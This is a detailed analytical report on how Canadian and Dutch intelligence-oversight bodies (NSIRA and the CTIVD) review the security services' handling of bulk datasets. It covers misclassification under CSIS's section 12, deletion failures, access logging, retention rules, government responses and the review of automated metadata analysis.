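CSIS applied to the Federal Court on 23 November 2021. The CSIS employee who made the application stated in her affidavit that "no searches were conducted for intelligence purposes". The head of CSIS's data branch had raised concerns about this wording in an earlier draft, noting that CSIS could also say it had run checks and stopped them once it invoked the dataset rules.

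The judge, Richard Mosley, appointed an independent lawyer, Gordon Cameron, to assist the court because this kind of application was new. Mosley refused to sign the authorisations as CSIS had drafted them, partly because CSIS seemed to want "carte blanche" to revise the data. On 10 March 2022 he authorised CSIS to keep the datasets for two years. He required CSIS to notify the court of any updates other than changes to contact details, and to state in any report that used the data how it had obtained the information.

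NSIRA doubts that the court knew everything it should have. Federal Court records show that Mosley knew CSIS had compared the data with its operational holdings, and he saw no reason to believe that it had withheld material facts. NSIRA thinks CSIS should also have told him that its own staff disagreed about what they could do with the data before the dataset rules applied. CSIS had also answered Mosley's objection to the broad classes by pointing to the safeguards in the dataset rules, without mentioning that these might not apply while it held data under section 12.

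A month after the authorisation, CSIS had adopted its new reading and believed that the court supported it. The judgment supports it only in part. Mosley found it reasonable to collect this data under section 12 to assess whether the people in it were threats, but he wrote that data without a direct and immediate link to a threat would not fall within section 12. CSIS had also not asked him to choose between its two readings.

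Cameron wanted CSIS to report its queries to the court periodically, in case data from the datasets ended up in the section 12 databases. Mosley decided against this because he thought NSIRA was better placed to notice if that happened. NSIRA later found that CSIS had kept names from the urgent searches in its section 12 system without meeting the legal test.

### A dataset about thousands of Canadians

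The other case never reached a court. NSIRA's public version leaves out what the data was and who supplied it, but the order of events is fairly clear.

CSIS first briefed the Privy Council Office and Public Safety Canada about the dataset in a document that discussed collecting it under the dataset rules. Staff would have used the 90-day evaluation period to find out whether the dataset was Canadian or publicly available. Two CSIS branches, including the data branch, then asked the Deputy Director of Operations to approve collecting it under section 12 instead. NSIRA could not find out why the plan had changed.

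The memo to the Deputy Director did not mention that some of the data was probably stolen, and it did not analyse the effect on privacy or whether CSIS needed a warrant. CSIS's dataset policies also committed it not to collect hacked or stolen datasets, so it would have been awkward to collect this data under the dataset rules. The Deputy Director wrote that she was "not sold on the rationale" but accepted that the data "may indeed assist" an investigation, and approved the collection.

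CSIS analysed the dataset and sent a report on it to other parts of government, but did no further intelligence analysis. If CSIS had classified the data as a Canadian dataset, its analysis would have counted as exploitation, and it would have needed a judge's authorisation beforehand. CSIS staff later argued for keeping the data because it might help with a future analysis of targeting trends. When NSIRA reported, CSIS had still not decided whether to keep it. The data was on a shared drive with controlled access, but nothing prevented staff from copying it elsewhere.

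NSIRA found no objective facts linking the dataset to a threat when CSIS collected it. It agreed that the data might be useful, and thought the collection might have met the easier test under the dataset rules. The case is a good example of misclassification because CSIS might have been able to obtain the data lawfully, but only by going through the checks that it avoided.

### How CSIS and Parliament responded

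According to Global News' *Canadian spy agency's big data program is breaking the law*, CSIS rejected NSIRA's view that information from one incident was not strictly necessary to keep. CSIS called this interpretation "overly narrow" and said it would unreasonably impede its work. NSIRA had observed that, under the dictionary meaning of "strictly necessary", the information would have to be indispensable. That is a hard standard for an investigator to meet before knowing where a lead will go. But section 12 also requires reasonable grounds to suspect a threat, and even under a looser reading of "strictly necessary", CSIS would still lack the facts that NSIRA found missing.

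CSIS did agree to send the uncensored review to the Federal Court. In speaking notes for the parliamentary committee examining Bill C-70, Public Safety Canada said that CSIS welcomed the findings and blamed the complexity of the rules for "interpretative differences".

According to openparliament.ca, the MP Alistair MacGregor called the review "pretty scathing" and asked CSIS for an assurance that new powers would not lead to another one like it. Noël, the Intelligence Commissioner, pointed out that the review covered an early period. He also testified, according to openparliament.ca, that he deals only with datasets that are not related to threats. He therefore has no say in whether CSIS is right to place a list under section 12.

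Parliament then largely settled which rules come first, in CSIS's favour. Under the version of the Act published by the Government of Canada, data has counted as a dataset since June 2024 only if CSIS cannot collect or keep it under its other powers. Parliament also repealed the "directly and immediately" clause that NSIRA had relied on. CSIS therefore has to consider section 12 first. But the new definition does not settle what data section 12 covers, and the more data CSIS handles under that section, the less the Commissioner and the court can check.

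The amendments also changed when the 180-day evaluation period starts. If CSIS concludes that section 12 information is a dataset, the Act treats it as collected on the day of that conclusion, and the period starts then. The provision sets no deadline for reaching the conclusion. If CSIS could justify holding the passenger list under section 12 for a year, it could then reclassify it and still have 180 days to apply to keep it. NSIRA had argued that CSIS must destroy the dataset about thousands of Canadians, in part because the evaluation period had passed. CSIS could now contest that argument in a similar case.

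### The Dutch definition

The Dutch services have less to gain from choosing a different power. Their definition of a bulk dataset depends on its contents and does not exclude data that a service may hold under its ordinary powers. The choice of power affects how long they may keep the data, but they cannot take a passenger list out of the bulk rules by calling it necessary for an investigation. They still have to decide whether the data fits the definition. The CTIVD considers this fairly easy in most cases, but describes four difficulties.

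- **What is personal data?** A dataset without personal data cannot be a bulk dataset. A phone number may belong to a person, but it may also be out of use, shared by several people or assigned to a device. An IP address may belong to a router inside a network. Whether the numbers are personal data therefore depends on the context.
- **What is a majority?** Most of the data must concern people or organisations of no interest to the service. This is hard to apply to a file with many kinds of technical data and some personal details. A service could count rows, columns or people and get different answers.
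- **Who counts as investigated?** A service may be investigating an organisation but not everyone connected with it. If it obtains the organisation's membership list, one officer could call the list targeted data and another could call it a bulk dataset.
- **Where does one dataset end?** The definition does not make clear when a service may combine small datasets or must split a large one. If the AIVD received a new passenger file every month, it could register one dataset or twelve. The answer can affect who may use the data and when the service has to stop using it.

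Even the CTIVD is sometimes unsure how to classify a dataset, so training staff better would not solve the problem. It recommends that the services or the government clarify the definition of a bulk dataset or how to apply it. A more precise definition would make decisions more consistent, but a threshold such as a fixed number of rows would give staff a reason to split files. The CTIVD sensibly focuses its recommendation on covering every collection that is as intrusive as a bulk dataset.

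Both countries also rely on the people who bring in the data to recognise what it is. In the Netherlands, some datasets were never reported to the specialist team, particularly older ones at the MIVD, which handled them differently partly because it compartmentalises some of its work. The CTIVD found that the services had sometimes failed to recognise collections as bulk datasets, and recommends further measures to prevent this.

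CSIS gave its collectors even less help. Its course for intelligence officers included workshops where groups practised distinguishing datasets from section 12 information, but CSIS dropped them after March 2020. Other operational staff had one round of training in 2019, based on an interpretation that CSIS has since abandoned. NSIRA recommended scenario-based workshops so that staff would know when to ask a specialist. Such workshops would help with honest mistakes, but not in a case like the dataset about thousands of Canadians, where the data branch itself helped draft the request to use section 12.

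### Signs that a service has misclassified data

To find unregistered datasets, a reviewer can search ordinary storage, including attachments to reports, for large tables of names, birth dates or phone numbers, as NSIRA did. CSIS's policy required analysts to attach query results to a report and save another copy in its corporate repository, so data can end up far from its original location. Temporary folders are also worth searching, because a 2021 CSIS direction lets staff temporarily hold threat-related and other information if the two are "inextricably co-mingled". The direction does not define that phrase, and CSIS kept such data on units' shared drives without central monitoring.

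For each large file, a reviewer can estimate how many of the people in it have a known link to an investigation by drawing, for example, 200 rows at random and asking the responsible officer why the service needs each one. If the officer can explain only three, the file is probably a bulk dataset, whatever its label. This would not settle whether section 12 allowed CSIS to collect the file, but it would show how much the justification depends on people with no known connection to a threat.

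The paperwork can show whether the service changed its mind about the legal basis, and why. For the dataset about thousands of Canadians, the brief and the later memo proposed different legal powers, and the memo's drafters left out that some of the data was probably stolen. Staff may have a good reason to change the power they rely on, such as learning more about the data. A change needs a closer look if no new facts explain it, or if staff write that the data "may assist" when the law requires it to be strictly necessary.

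In the Netherlands, a reviewer can also check whether a service has split or combined files from the same source, and whether this changed who could use them or when their time limits expired.

In both countries, it helps a reviewer to compare the day a file arrived, the day somebody first searched it and the day the service classified it. In Canada, a search before classification could be a lawful use of section 12, but CSIS should be able to show why the data was strictly necessary at the time. A long gap before classification has mattered more since the 2024 amendments, because the evaluation period for section 12 data now starts only when CSIS decides that it has a dataset.

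## Checking access, logs and deletion inside an agency's systems

A reviewer with direct access to an agency's systems can check the agency's account of which datasets it holds, who may use them and what it has deleted. Reviewers in Canada and the Netherlands have done so, and in both countries the agencies turned out to hold data they should have destroyed.

### How copies survived CSIS's clean-up

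In 2018 and 2019 CSIS inventoried its holdings to find the data it would have to delete once the dataset rules took effect. It removed personal information from some operational reports and added notes saying so. On 5 September 2019 it assured the minister that it had made significant efforts to comply and had destroyed datasets that met neither the section 12 test nor the new one.

While preparing for the new law, CSIS created some of the data that it later failed to delete. The law would require it to remove Canadians' records from foreign datasets, so its technical analysts practised on datasets it already held. According to NSIRA, these exercises produced files of extracted Canadian records, which CSIS stored in its corporate repository. When CSIS destroyed a foreign dataset, the records extracted from it remained in the repository.

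CSIS found some of the undeleted data itself. A former employee of the data branch came across a complete pre-evaluation copy of a foreign dataset, which still contained Canadians' records. Another employee found extracted Canadian records in a place that only designated employees could open. The branch then reviewed what had gone wrong. In 2019 managers had told staff to delete the datasets, but nobody had told them to look for other copies or extracted records. Staff searched again and found a significant amount of further data.

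CSIS had therefore cleaned up twice by October 2022, when NSIRA found the tens of thousands of entries about Canadians in the corporate repository. Some came from foreign datasets that CSIS had destroyed, and others from datasets that were awaiting approval or already approved. So the Intelligence Commissioner could approve a foreign dataset after the records about Canadians had been removed from it, while CSIS still held those records in another system.

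CSIS replied that the work predated the dataset rules and that it was "unclear if this presents a legal or compliance risk". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier decision to destroy similar files on the ground that it was keeping them unlawfully. NSIRA could not see how CSIS distinguished the two groups of files.

NSIRA also tested the notes in the operational reports. Before the dataset rules took effect, CSIS had listed certain reports as containing Canadian datasets. NSIRA looked up reports from that list and found that CSIS had removed the data from a number of them. The other two still contained it, and staff had cited one of them in another report as recently as August 2022. NSIRA considered this equivalent to querying a Canadian dataset without authorisation. Because NSIRA worked from CSIS's own list, it could not find reports that CSIS had never listed this way, and it concluded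 that CSIS had not searched all its systems exhaustively.

### Where the copies came from

The CSIS system that holds approved datasets has most of the controls a reviewer would want. CSIS gives access to two groups of designated employees, one to evaluate datasets and the other to query and exploit them. It logs what they do and sets a retention period when it loads the data. An investigator requesting a search must supply information, which the analyst uses to select a justification.

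Most of the copies arise outside that system. A dataset may arrive by email, on a USB stick or on an external drive, sometimes in several versions, and the data branch has to make sure nobody keeps the spares. The application to keep a dataset may contain extracts from it. CSIS's policy is to save search results in both an operational report and the corporate repository, which creates more copies. Because staff do much of this by hand, raw data can also remain on their computers and in their email folders.

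If CSIS held the invented passenger list, one match could therefore be stored in the list, an operational report, the repository, an analyst's computer and somebody's inbox. A retention period on the list would only cover the copy in the list. CSIS and NSIRA both need a record of what each search produced, but the repository could provide that record by linking to the report instead of holding a second copy of the data. NSIRA recommended that CSIS stop duplicating information from the operational system and search both systems for anything it should have destroyed.

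The vacancies and unsuitable tools that NSIRA criticised probably made the problem worse. More staff could have traced more copies, but the copying policy would still have led to new ones.

### What the Dutch committee examined

The CTIVD's report 84, adopted on 11 June 2026, covers what the AIVD and MIVD do with bulk datasets after acquiring them, from preparing the data to destroying it. It leaves out how the services acquire datasets, what they share with foreign services, and bulk data from interception. The report therefore can't show whether a foreign partner still has a copy of a dataset that the AIVD has destroyed.

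CTIVD staff searched the services' systems themselves. They read internal policies, requests to ministers and the notifications the services must send to the committee, and they questioned employees. They then chose a sample of datasets based on risk and followed them through several stages of use.

A risk-based sample helps reviewers find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. If a reviewer picks the ten datasets most likely to have problems and finds late reviews in three of them, the rate among all datasets is probably lower than 30 per cent. The CTIVD published neither the size of its sample nor the number of faults. But it wrote no secret version of the report, and the public text includes every kind of unlawful or careless conduct it found. NSIRA's review, by contrast, has blanked-out passages that make it harder for readers to learn what happened.

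### Three access regimes

The minister places each bulk dataset under one of three access regimes, depending mainly on how much the dataset intrudes on privacy. The regime also determines how often a service must reassess a dataset it obtained under its general powers.

| Access regime | Who may use the data | Extra conditions | Longest time before reassessment (general powers) |
|---|---|---|---|
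| Standard | Employees who need it for their task | None | 36 months |
| Restricted | Teams with permission, and designated groups of staff | Team permission lasts up to 12 months and is renewable | 24 months |
| Strictly restricted | Teams with permission, and designated groups of staff | As for restricted, and teams may only look up details that their head has approved, with reasons | 12 months |

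The AIVD and MIVD hold passenger data of the kind in the invented example as a bulk dataset. Airlines have to supply this data to the Royal Marechaussee, which guards the Dutch border. If the minister placed such a list under the strictly restricted regime, an officer could not browse it. The officer's team would first need permission from the head of the service, who decides after advice from the legal department. The team's own head would then have to approve the passport number or name the officer wanted to look up. The designated groups, which mostly do supporting work such as technical tasks, do not need these approvals.

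### Two sets of time limits

General powers cover buying data, receiving it from informants or foreign services, and collecting public information. The head of the service must decide at the intervals in the table whether to remove datasets obtained this way. Datasets obtained through special powers, such as hacking and the use of agents, have the 18-month limit. The minister may extend this by one year at a time, but only if keeping the data is necessary and proportionate and less intrusive means would not be enough.

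To keep a passenger list it obtained by hacking for ten years, the AIVD would need nine renewals from the minister, and the CTIVD could carry out a binding check on each one. If the AIVD had bought the same list and the minister had put it under the standard regime, the service would need only three internal reviews. If the bought list were strictly restricted, it would need a review every year, but the head of the service would still decide alone.

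Hacked datasets are subject to stricter rules, but the CTIVD found that datasets from general powers tend to be more sensitive, since the services more often place them under the two tighter regimes. The more sensitive data therefore tends to have the weaker outside check. The CTIVD recommends basing the rules on how intrusive the data is. This seems right, since a passenger's privacy is affected just as much whether the AIVD bought the data or hacked it.

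Some datasets also change over time. Suppose that an agent supplies a new passenger file every month and the AIVD overwrites the old one. A time limit based on the age of the rows would never expire, while one based on the age of the dataset might force the AIVD to destroy rows it received last week. The law is ambiguous, so the CTIVD and the services have agreed to use the age of the dataset. This prevents indefinite storage, and the AIVD can still keep the new rows by asking for a renewal, which adds some paperwork.

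### What worked and what went wrong

The services assess privacy fairly well. An intelligence team drafts a proposal from a template, and the legal department can change it before it goes to the head of the service and the minister. When the AIVD and MIVD separately assessed the same dataset, they proposed the same regime. Fewer than 5 per cent of the services' notifications to the CTIVD were more than eight days late. Access to datasets under the standard regime was also in order.

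Both services use the same rules of thumb, so they can agree with each other and still be too lenient. A dataset is more likely to get a lighter regime if the public can easily access it. The services sometimes labelled a dataset from a foreign partner as publicly accessible without being able to establish that it was. They also gave this label to data that had briefly been for sale online, including leaked data, which the people concerned had not chosen to publish. The CTIVD did not consider this unlawful, but thought that the label was a poor guide to the intrusion in such cases.

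The most serious problem was that, in several cases, employees had access to restricted and strictly restricted data without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended. The CTIVD considers these cases unlawful. Some resulted from weaknesses in how the services enforce permissions, and others from the scattered and partly outdated systems that hold the data. To their credit, the services discovered and reported most of the incidents themselves, but the total therefore depends on how well they detect such incidents.

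The CTIVD also found that the services had reassessed some datasets obtained under general powers late or not at all. When they did reassess datasets, their reasons made sense to the committee, and some reassessments led them to destroy data. A service that misses a reassessment may therefore keep data it would otherwise have destroyed.

The MIVD had stored some bulk data that nobody was managing. Several datasets had no valid end date, and the CTIVD could not establish which datasets the stored data belonged to. The MIVD destroyed this data during the inquiry, which ended the breach but probably also made it impossible to find out whose data it was.

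Dutch law distinguishes between removing data, which puts it in an archive from which the service can restore it, and destroying it permanently. The services had no common policy for either. Some systems delete data automatically when its retention period ends, while others rely on an employee, so data may be kept too long or only partly deleted. The services also had no specific policy for deleting bulk data from physical media such as hard drives.

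As in Canada, the Dutch services kept material from the preparation stage longer than they should have. A small group of employees had access to the raw version of discarded data for a disproportionately long time. The services also keep the "quick scan" they make of a dataset's contents and structure, even after destroying the dataset.

### Why the logs do not show who was authorised

The Dutch services log who looks up which data. The CTIVD considers this adequate for investigating a leak, because the log can identify everyone who requested the leaked data, but inadequate for detecting unauthorised use. A reviewer can see that an officer searched a restricted dataset on a given day, but often can't tell whether the officer was allowed to.

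The log does not record which permissions and authorisation rules applied at the time of a search. The services sometimes change the rules, and employees move between departments, so a reviewer who checks an old search against today's permissions can misjudge it. A lawful search can look unlawful because the team's permission has since expired, and an unlawful search can look lawful because the officer's new team has since obtained permission.

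It is also hard to tell from the log whether an officer only retrieved a record or went on to use it. The difference matters because a name that appears briefly on a screen affects a person's privacy less than one that enters an investigation file.

These gaps weaken one of the favourable findings. The CTIVD examined the logs of the datasets in its sample and saw no irregular use. Such a check should catch an officer who runs thousands of searches at night, but it is much less likely to catch an ordinary search by someone whose permission ended the week before.

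### The binding power over renewals

When a service extends the retention period of a dataset obtained with a special power, the CTIVD can declare the extension unlawful and require the service to destroy the data. The minister can appeal. The CTIVD has had this authority since July 2024 but had not formally used it by the time of report 84. In one case it saw reason to use it and told the service, which withdrew its request for an extension and did not keep the data beyond the original period.

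The CTIVD concludes from this case that the power is essential. Earlier events support that conclusion, though one case alone would be weak evidence for it. In September 2020 the Dutch government refused to follow the CTIVD's recommendation to destroy certain bulk datasets. It argued that the services had lawfully assessed the datasets' relevance and that destroying data of such operational value would be irresponsible. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom then complained to the CTIVD's separate complaints department, which can issue binding orders. In 2022 the department ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets, according to a civil service memo released with the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

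In *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order*, Bits of Freedom cites this history and report 84 as reasons for strong, binding oversight in the coming revision of the intelligence law. The CTIVD's binding power does not cover datasets from general powers, where it found both the missed reviews and more of the sensitive data. It can only recommend that a service destroy those datasets, as it did in 2020. The services could answer that the CTIVD has found the current legal safeguards sufficient and mainly criticises how they apply them, but the CTIVD would still lack binding power over these datasets.

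### The government's reply

The interior and defence ministers replied on 1 July 2026. They accepted most of the thirteen recommendations in full or in part and rejected one.

| CTIVD recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent staff from overlooking bulk datasets | Accepted. New policy and training already cover most of it |
| 2. Clarify the definition of a bulk dataset or its application | Accepted through a review of internal policy. The definition itself stays until the new law |
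| 3. Bring data together and strengthen central control | Accepted, but some datasets will stay in separate systems |
| 4. Create a framework for deciding when to assess datasets in combination | Rejected |
| 5. Treat data as not public if its status is uncertain, and clarify how this affects the privacy assessment | Largely accepted. The government still maintains that leaked or paid-for data can count as public |
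| 6. Improve control of access to restricted data | Accepted. A new application will link access to the duration of a permission |
| 7. Improve logging and make changes in authorisation visible | Accepted. The level of detail depends partly on what is technically feasible |
| 8. Study ways to trace how data contributes to intelligence, and improve current practice | Accepted with reservations about storage and other costs |
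| 9. Put the use of bulk data for supporting work on a lawful footing | Accepted. The new law will address it, and the services will discuss the interim with the CTIVD |
| 10 and 11. Carry out missed reassessments and prevent new delays | Accepted. The services have completed them all and now track the dates centrally |
| 12. Base the rules on intrusion instead of the power used | Undecided. The government will consider it for the new law |
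| 13. Shorten retention during technical preparation | Accepted, but the services want to keep full data for a short time in case new information makes it useful |

The rejected recommendation concerns how datasets reveal more when combined. A passenger list shows where somebody flew, and a subscriber file shows who owns a phone number. By adding a file of phone locations, an officer could follow a named traveller from the airport to a hotel. The services normally assess each dataset separately. They had assessed a few together but had no clear policy on when to do so.

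The government replied that the regulation requires a separate assessment of each dataset, unless several in fact form one dataset. It also feared that the services would have to consider all their datasets together, which would put even harmless ones under stricter rules. A telephone directory would then need the same protection as a file of private messages because an officer might use both. This is a fair objection to assessing everything in combination, but the CTIVD had asked only for a way to decide when a combined assessment is needed. The government itself wrote in its letter that the services combine data to establish whether somebody has links to a foreign state. A framework could start with the datasets that officers regularly search together and leave the others out.

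The government relies on an explanation of the new Code of Criminal Procedure under which a source can be public even if few people could afford it. But it has agreed that a high price can be a reason not to treat a dataset as public, which narrows the dispute over public data. It also says that the content of the data matters more than whether it is labelled public when the minister chooses a regime.

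The promises on access and logging will take longer to test. The government expects the technical changes to take a long time and gives no completion date. The planned link between access and permissions should prevent many of the incidents the CTIVD described, because a team would lose access on the day its permission expired. It would help less with an employee who changes teams, unless the move is also recorded in the system.

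In August, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), and the defence minister answered questions from parliament. They partly blamed the shortcomings on scattered data and equally scattered safeguards, which create paperwork and increase the risk of human error. They acknowledged that the CTIVD had found similar shortcomings in two earlier reports, which had led to the present access rules. They also wrote that controls were adequate even where the systems could not enforce a safeguard automatically. This is hard to reconcile with the CTIVD's finding that the measures for restricted data were inadequate.

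The services have had an internal system for reporting incidents since April 2023, and they agreed a protocol with the CTIVD on who must be told about which incidents. The ministers do not intend to report incidents to parliament outside the annual reports and other established channels. Parliament will therefore depend largely on the CTIVD to learn whether unauthorised access has become less common.

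### Reconstructing a lawful and an unlawful search

In a hypothetical case, an AIVD officer looks up a passport number in a strictly restricted passenger list on 3 March. She moves to another team on 1 May and repeats the search on 20 May, because her old access still works. Her new team gets permission to use the list on 10 June, and a reviewer arrives in July. The reviewer would need the following fields.

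| Log field | Search on 3 March: lawful | Search on 20 May: unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Officer 417 | Officer 417 |
| Dataset and search term | Passenger list, one passport number | Passenger list, the same passport number |
| Access regime that day | Strictly restricted | Strictly restricted |
| End date of the dataset | 30 September | 30 September |
| Employee's team that day | Team A | Team B |
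| Team permission that day | Valid from 1 January to 31 December | None |
| Approved lookup request | Approved by the head of Team A on 2 March, with reasons | None for Team B |
| Why the system allowed access | Team A's permission | Team A's permission, still linked to the officer |
| What happened to the result | Copied into an investigation report | Emailed to a colleague |

A log with only the date, the employee and the search would show the same officer running the same search twice. If the reviewer checked it against the permissions in force in July, both searches would appear lawful, because both teams have permission by then. The reviewer can tell the searches apart if the log also includes the team, its permission and the lookup request, provided that the system saves these details at the time of the search or keeps a dated history of every change.

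The reason for access helps the reviewer find the cause. Here the service failed to withdraw the officer's access when she moved, so the reviewer should look for other employees who changed teams. The reviewer still has to read the lookup request for the March search, because it may have been approved without good reasons. The last field shows where the results went, so the service can delete the email and any record of the May search in its investigation files.

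## Reviewing automated data analysis in the Netherlands

The CTIVD has been trying to check the Dutch services' automated analyses since 2018, but at first the services kept too few records for it to determine whether the analyses were lawful.

### Which analyses need approval

The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 took effect in May 2018 and was the first Dutch law to regulate automated data analysis by the AIVD and MIVD. Article 60 gives them a general power to analyse data. According to the CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage IV* (2020), the last of four progress reports on the Act, this power covers everything from simple look-ups to profiling. Staff can use it without the minister's permission or a review by the TIB, the panel that rules on special powers before the services use them.

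Article 50 has stricter rules for metadata from bulk interception. Metadata is information about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. If a service wants to identify people or organisations by analysing this metadata automatically, the minister must give permission and the TIB must find that permission lawful.

| What the service does | Example | Article | Approval under the 2017 Act |
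|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses data that does not come from bulk interception | Searches a passenger list for people who keep landing in the same city | 60 | None |
| Analyses metadata from bulk interception to identify people or organisations | Works out from intercepted call records who uses an unknown number | 50 | Minister and TIB, for up to a year |
| Analyses the same metadata for another purpose | Measures how much traffic passes between two countries | 60 | None |
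| Selects the content of intercepted communications | Picks out the emails sent from one address | 50 | Minister and TIB, for three months |

Whether an analysis needs approval therefore depends more on how the service obtained the data than on the analysis itself. Suppose the AIVD wants to find the user of an unknown number in a month of call records. It needs approval for the analysis if it intercepted the records in bulk from a satellite link. If it got the same records by hacking a phone company, it needed approval for the hack but needs none for the analysis. The minister must now set an access regime for such a dataset, which governs who may use the data, but nobody outside the service approves the particular analysis.

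An analysis under Article 60 must still have a specific purpose and be necessary and proportionate. The services must also monitor their algorithms and models from development through to daily use, and correct them when they perform badly.

The Act also bans a service from taking a decision with substantial consequences for people solely because of the result of an automated analysis, as the CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage II* (2019) explains. A human has to assess the result first. In the invented search of two million passengers, which produced about 2,000 mistaken matches and 18 correct ones, the AIVD could not automatically put everyone who matched on a watch list. But an officer who spent ten seconds on each name could get through the whole list in under six hours, and would probably catch few of the mistakes. The ban is only useful if the officer has enough time and information to recognise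 and reject mistaken matches.

### The dispute over simple searches

The services and the oversight bodies disagreed about how much of this daily work article 50 covered. The services wanted to distinguish simple analyses from complex ones, and the ministers referred to this idea too. They argued that the approval procedure is disproportionately heavy for analyses that hardly intrude on privacy. On a strict reading, an officer who looks up one number in intercepted metadata to find its user needs the same approval as a colleague who maps the contacts of an entire group.

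The TIB and the CTIVD rejected the distinction in a joint letter to parliament on 23 November 2018. They relied on the history of the Act and on what they considered a reasonable interpretation of it. They mainly argued that simple steps can add up to a serious intrusion. For example, an officer could look up a number, find the number it calls most often, and then check where both phones are at night. Together, these steps may reveal who somebody's partner is.

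The CTIVD's *Bijlage bij de tweede Voortgangsrapportage* (2019) adds that complex techniques, such as applying a profile, are not always very intrusive, because intrusiveness depends on the data and on what the service plans to do with the result. This is a good reason not to use complexity as the test, but it does not resolve the complaint about paperwork. A test based on intrusion would be fairer to both sides, although an officer who starts with one look-up may not know how far the search will go.

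By May 2019 the services had moved closer to the oversight bodies' reading in their general policy. The CTIVD then considered it clear that article 50 covers every analysis of intercepted metadata aimed at identifying people or organisations. The ministers wanted to gain experience with the safeguards before the 2020 evaluation of the Act, and to use that experience to continue the discussion about lighter forms of analysis.

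The two sides also had to work out how detailed a request for permission should be. One permission can cover many analyses over a year, so a broad request saves a lot of paperwork. But the minister and the TIB need to know which investigation the analysis is for, its aim, and which techniques and datasets the service will use. The CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III* (2019) records that the TIB had so far found every AIVD request unlawful, while the MIVD had obtained permission for analysis to support military operations. Whether the complaint about paperwork is justified therefore depends partly on how well the services write their requests, since a well-defined request could cover a year of simple searches.

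In 2020 the CTIVD raised two broader objections. The Act protected the content of communications much better than metadata, although European courts had held that metadata can reveal people's contacts, movements and internet history, and that analysing it requires adequate safeguards. The Act also had no extra safeguards for analysing bulk datasets from sources other than interception. The CTIVD asked for both points, and the distinction between simple and complex analysis, to be considered in the evaluation of the Act, which an independent committee had begun in May 2020.

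### One week of logs in 2018

During this dispute, the CTIVD tested whether it could check metadata analysis in practice. In October and November 2018 it requested a week of logs from three applications on the AIVD's data platform, which the MIVD also used. One was a search tool, one analysed networks of contacts, and one ran database queries.

The CTIVD could not establish whether the analyses in these logs were lawful. The services had set up the logs to protect information security, so they lacked essential details. The CTIVD could not trace automatically who had access to the data or what their task was, and therefore could not link an analysis to an investigation or a permission. The AIVD could not do this either.

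The CTIVD has direct access to the services' systems, so in principle it could have examined each analysis individually. It rejected this approach because it would require a disproportionate number of staff. It argued that the services have a legal duty to monitor their own data processing, and that outside oversight should be able to build on those internal controls. Relying on internal controls is realistic because staff use automated analysis tools every day, but it makes a service with poor controls harder to catch.

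The services banned their own staff from analysing metadata under article 50 until the article's scope was clear enough internally. They made an exception for analysis to protect military personnel, which the defence minister had authorised and the TIB had approved.

### The 2019 baseline

From January to March 2019, the CTIVD assessed how the services had implemented article 60. It examined their policies and procedures but not the analyses themselves. Its ratings therefore estimate the risk of unlawful conduct and do not establish that any took place. A medium rating means that shortcomings could lead to unlawful conduct. A high rating means that policies or procedures are missing or conflict with the law, or that the service has acted unlawfully in practice.

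The CTIVD gave both services a high rating for how they defined automated analysis. The services broadly accepted the CTIVD's legal framework but had not worked out in their own policies which activities it covered. If a department does not regard its software as automated analysis, it may not apply the safeguards.

The CTIVD then considered how the services checked that their techniques worked. It expected them to test an algorithm during and after development, document the tests, and make sure officers understood the algorithm well enough to interpret the results. The AIVD had a policy that covered the main points, though not every department that developed or tested algorithms had instructions for applying it. The MIVD had no policy on this and few instructions.

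Both services also received a high rating for safeguards in investigations. They had not explained to staff how to weigh the intrusion before an analysis, or how far to rely on an unverified result. An officer who knew that the Act bans automated decisions might therefore still not know what to check before acting on a match.

The ratings changed as follows over the four progress reports.

| Subject | December 2018 | May 2019 | November 2019 | August 2020 |
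|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50: metadata analysis | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Article 60: definition of automated analysis | Not rated | High | High | Medium overall |
| Article 60: checks on techniques | Not rated | AIVD medium, MIVD high | AIVD medium, MIVD high | Medium overall |
| Article 60: safeguards in investigations | Not rated | High | High | Medium overall |

### The second sample found unlawful analysis

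In September 2019 the CTIVD's technical specialists returned to article 50. They requested logs from six applications on the AIVD's network, two of which they had examined the year before, and looked at how one MIVD application recorded its use. They also requested reference files, such as lists of who had access to which data.

As with look-ups, the CTIVD needs more than a log entry to review an automated analysis. If an officer ran a network analysis on 12 September, the CTIVD would have to establish whether she was trying to identify somebody, whether the data included intercepted metadata, and whether a permission valid on that day covered her investigation, the datasets and the technique. It wanted to automate most of these checks.

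The CTIVD found large differences between the applications:

- The network-analysis tool had improved. It now recorded what staff did and which sources the results came from, but not which data they had included in the analysis. In a few cases the CTIVD could not identify the employee.
- The logs of the database query tool had not changed, and a few contained only part of the query.
- Two applications that could run almost any kind of analysis kept no record of what staff did. The AIVD also had no complete list of their users.
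- Two search tools produced logs that the CTIVD could not interpret properly, and neither recorded whether the results contained intercepted data.
- The MIVD application had an audit function and useful records of permissions, but the service did not yet use the function for internal checks.

The most flexible tools on the AIVD's network therefore had the worst records. Because these tools can run almost any analysis, a reviewer without a log can infer almost nothing about what an officer did with them. A simple search tool limits what an officer can do, so a reviewer can infer something even from a poor log.

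The reference files had gaps too. The AIVD could not supply an overview of which datasets came from bulk interception, or of who could use which datasets and applications. It had a file listing the employees in each team, but the file was incomplete, had no history and was not linked to permissions.

The CTIVD combined the logs and reference files of one application and found that some AIVD and MIVD employees had analysed intercepted metadata without a matching permission, which was unlawful. By then the AIVD had also found unlawful analysis itself and was investigating further. The CTIVD did not publish the number of employees or analyses, and any count would have been a minimum because the records were incomplete.

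### The unfinished sample of 2020

The CTIVD also began checking a sample of analyses under article 60, which would have shown whether the weaknesses in the 2019 baseline affected daily practice. The coronavirus pandemic prevented it from finishing. According to the CTIVD, the provisional findings suggested that the services had not yet translated the general rules on careful data processing into practical guidance for their staff.

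The CTIVD concluded that automated analysis as a whole was not testable, because the services mostly lacked effective internal controls and uniform working methods. Yet it lowered the risk rating for article 60 from high to medium. The services had adopted policies for both articles, analysed the impact of the rules and appointed two project leaders. A new joint team was also developing dashboards to monitor the use of data.

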